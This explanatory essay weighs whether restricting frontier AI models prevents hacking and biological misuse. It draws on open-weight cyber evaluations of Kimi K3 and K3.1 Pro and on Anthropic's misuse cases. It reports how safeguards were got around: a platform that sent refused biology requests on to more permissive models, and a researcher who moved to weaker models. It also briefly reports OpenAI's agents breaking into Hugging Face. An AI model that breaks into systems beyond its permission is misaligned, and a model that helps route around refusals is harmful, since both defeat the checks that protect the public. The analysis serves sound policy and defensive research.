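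All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. That could mean the restrictions and safeguards worked, or that the attackers were doing well enough without the stronger models. They relied heavily on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. For this sort of crime, the substitution share is probably close to 1, since a criminal shut out of Mythos can carry on with a weaker model.

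A Russian-speaking gang tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but failed.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what happens on its own models. If access limits push an attacker to an open-weight model on a private computer, Anthropic can no longer see what that attacker does. The cases therefore show what people do with public models, but not how many have switched to something else.

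An earlier Anthropic study used a larger sample, 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for their ability to have AI coordinate a whole attack, rather than for their technical skill. A good substitute for a restricted model must therefore be able to complete a long attack as well as answer questions about hacking.

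### Testing Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. In tests of building website interfaces, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American companies and officials had previously been reassured by estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

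A week later, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported a much weaker result for hacking in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their two tests, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit in stages, with some credit for the earlier ones. It might first crash the program, then read and change its memory, and finally run code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over.

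The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who is already inside has to complete 32 steps to finish the attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave each model ten attempts and limited how much text it could process in each one.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
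|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was therefore a poor substitute for the best closed models at writing exploits, the Mythos skill that had most worried Anthropic. It was a better substitute at attacking networks. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but an attacker with many potential victims can still breach some of them even if most attempts fail.

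The results were preliminary, and the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was also deliberately built with a route through it, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Those alarms could matter a lot in a real network. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-run attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

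The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An outsider with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without approved access, Kimi K3 may already have been more useful than a stronger model that refused.

The security company Irregular got a similarly mixed result when it ran Kimi K3 on its own computers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in the company's tests to complete an attack in a set of long, multi-stage scenarios. No publicly tested model had done this by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. But Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set, which requires finding flaws in real software.

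### The lag in months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That estimate came from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, before AISI had tested Kimi K3 the same way. It also predates any attempt to match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

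An open-weight model has since matched a member of the Mythos family. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Gap |
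|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three new networks | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

One of the new networks ran antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Neither model finished the hardest network. Mythos 5 again ran without its safeguards, while Kimi ran as released and refused nothing. The cost was about $42 per successful run, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos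 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), so it would deter few criminals.

Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Either the reduction was modest, or without it the model would have done even better than Mythos 5. Now that the weights are public, someone could also try to train the lost abilities back in.

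These results concern attacks on networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be well behind at writing exploits, as Kimi K3 was. Closed models have also improved. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so Anthropic's restrictions on its newer models may still deny attackers capabilities that no downloadable model offers.

This is an early test of Anthropic's 2 June forecast that many other developers would catch up within 6 to 12 months. On AISI's networks, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 arrived after about five months, slightly before that window opened. But one company, or two counting OpenAI with GPT-5.5, is not "many". The window runs until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast. Anthropic seems to have been roughly right about the speed and, if anything, to have slightly underestimated it.

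The head start was longer for the first Glasswing partners, who got Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, they had about seven months before an equivalent was free to download.

### What defenders did with the time

By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. This is good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weak evidence that the partners' users became safer, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

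In its June update on Glasswing, Anthropic did not report how many flaws had been repaired or how long repairs took, but it said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before releasing it. These checks could be the more lasting benefit, because users don't need to install a patch for a flaw that was fixed before release.

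How much the delay helped depends on how many of the flaws had a patch by November and how many of the affected machines had installed it. The share of machines patched may be much lower than the share of flaws with a patch, as the Coruna attacks on out-of-date iPhones suggest. The benefit also depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would ever have found and used, which can only be guessed. Anthropic and its partners could publish the number of repairs and the typical time they took without describing any unpatched flaw.

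An example with invented numbers shows how long a restriction can stay worthwhile. Suppose that outsiders would do 100 units of harm a month without the restriction, and that the restriction causes 30 units a month through leakage and lost defences. For the first seven months the substitution share, the fraction of the outsiders' harm that they can still do with other tools, is 0.3. The restriction therefore prevents 70 units a month, a net gain of 40. Then an equivalent open-weight model is released and the share rises to 0.9. The restriction now prevents only 10 units a month, 20 fewer than it causes. After another 14 months, these losses have cancelled the early gain of 280 units.

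In this example the developer should lift the restriction in the seventh month, as soon as the substitute appears. In practice the restriction would also hurt defenders less from then on, because they could download the open-weight model themselves. Keeping the restriction a little too long would therefore do less damage than in the example.

### The defenders who were left out

The American directive of June 2026 cut everyone off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including allied governments and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that these customers had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for less than two weeks, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

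Over the longer term, restricting access may change which models allies choose. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule meant to keep American hacking abilities away from adversaries could lead allies to depend more on a Chinese developer, although nobody can switch off a model they have already downloaded. Some defenders already use open-weight models in emergencies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the platform used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

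Small organisations and individuals waited longer for Mythos than Glasswing's partners did. In June, Anthropic's Claude Security still scanned customers' code with public models such as Opus 4.8, and got Mythos only in August. Individual defenders could not apply for access until October. A researcher approved that month had Mythos for only a few weeks before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

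A clinic probably lost little directly, because it mostly runs software that other organisations repair. The attacks Anthropic described also mostly exploited weaknesses that a clinic can reduce by protecting its passwords and patching its equipment, neither of which requires a frontier model.

Independent researchers may have lost more. Some examine software that no Glasswing partner maintains, and if they cannot find its flaws, perhaps nobody else will look until an attacker does. But defenders can also find substitutes. A researcher whom Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which had been open to individuals since before Glasswing began.

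Attackers can still switch models more easily than defenders can. A hospital's lawyers may forbid it to put patient data into a Chinese model, or its staff may not know how to run one. A criminal can use a stolen account or any model that works. Developers therefore should not assume that open-weight models make up for defenders' loss of access.

### Does biology differ?

The case for restricting biological advice depends on whether a novice who gets it could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

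On that evidence, keeping those models from beginners would probably have prevented little harm. The result may not hold for newer models, and it does not measure how much AI helps trained biologists. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer be sure this is true of its current models. It therefore launched Fable 5 with stronger limits on biological questions.

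The cases in Anthropic's September report involve working scientists, many of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, and their research could also help produce vaccines and treatments. Two of the cases show what happens when a model refuses.

In the first, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer returned within days and later set up the service to route biology questions to more permissive models, and the research continued.

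In the other case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher spent several weeks using two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help. The researcher found a substitute, but it was much worse, so the restriction still reduced the help they got.

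In biology, safeguards that screen only requests may also fail to distinguish treatments from threats. In two further cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, with largely medical aims, and the filters mostly let them continue. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and it doubts that any filter can reliably make this distinction in such technical work. It concludes that the strongest biological capabilities should go only to users in trusted access programmes, which would check the applicant's account and institution and keep enough data to detect misuse later. Checking the institution would have helped with the chikungunya application, which named civilian researchers but planned the work at a military institute. It would help less with scientists who do not know their programme's purpose. Anthropic says that most of the thousands of researchers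 in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their work was basic or defensive.

A restriction in biology would also have to last much longer than one in computer security. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years. AISI warns that its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind apply only to hacking. If the lag in biology were similar, five to seven months of restricted access would not be enough time to prepare, and most of the protection would have to come from controls on synthetic DNA, materials and laboratories.
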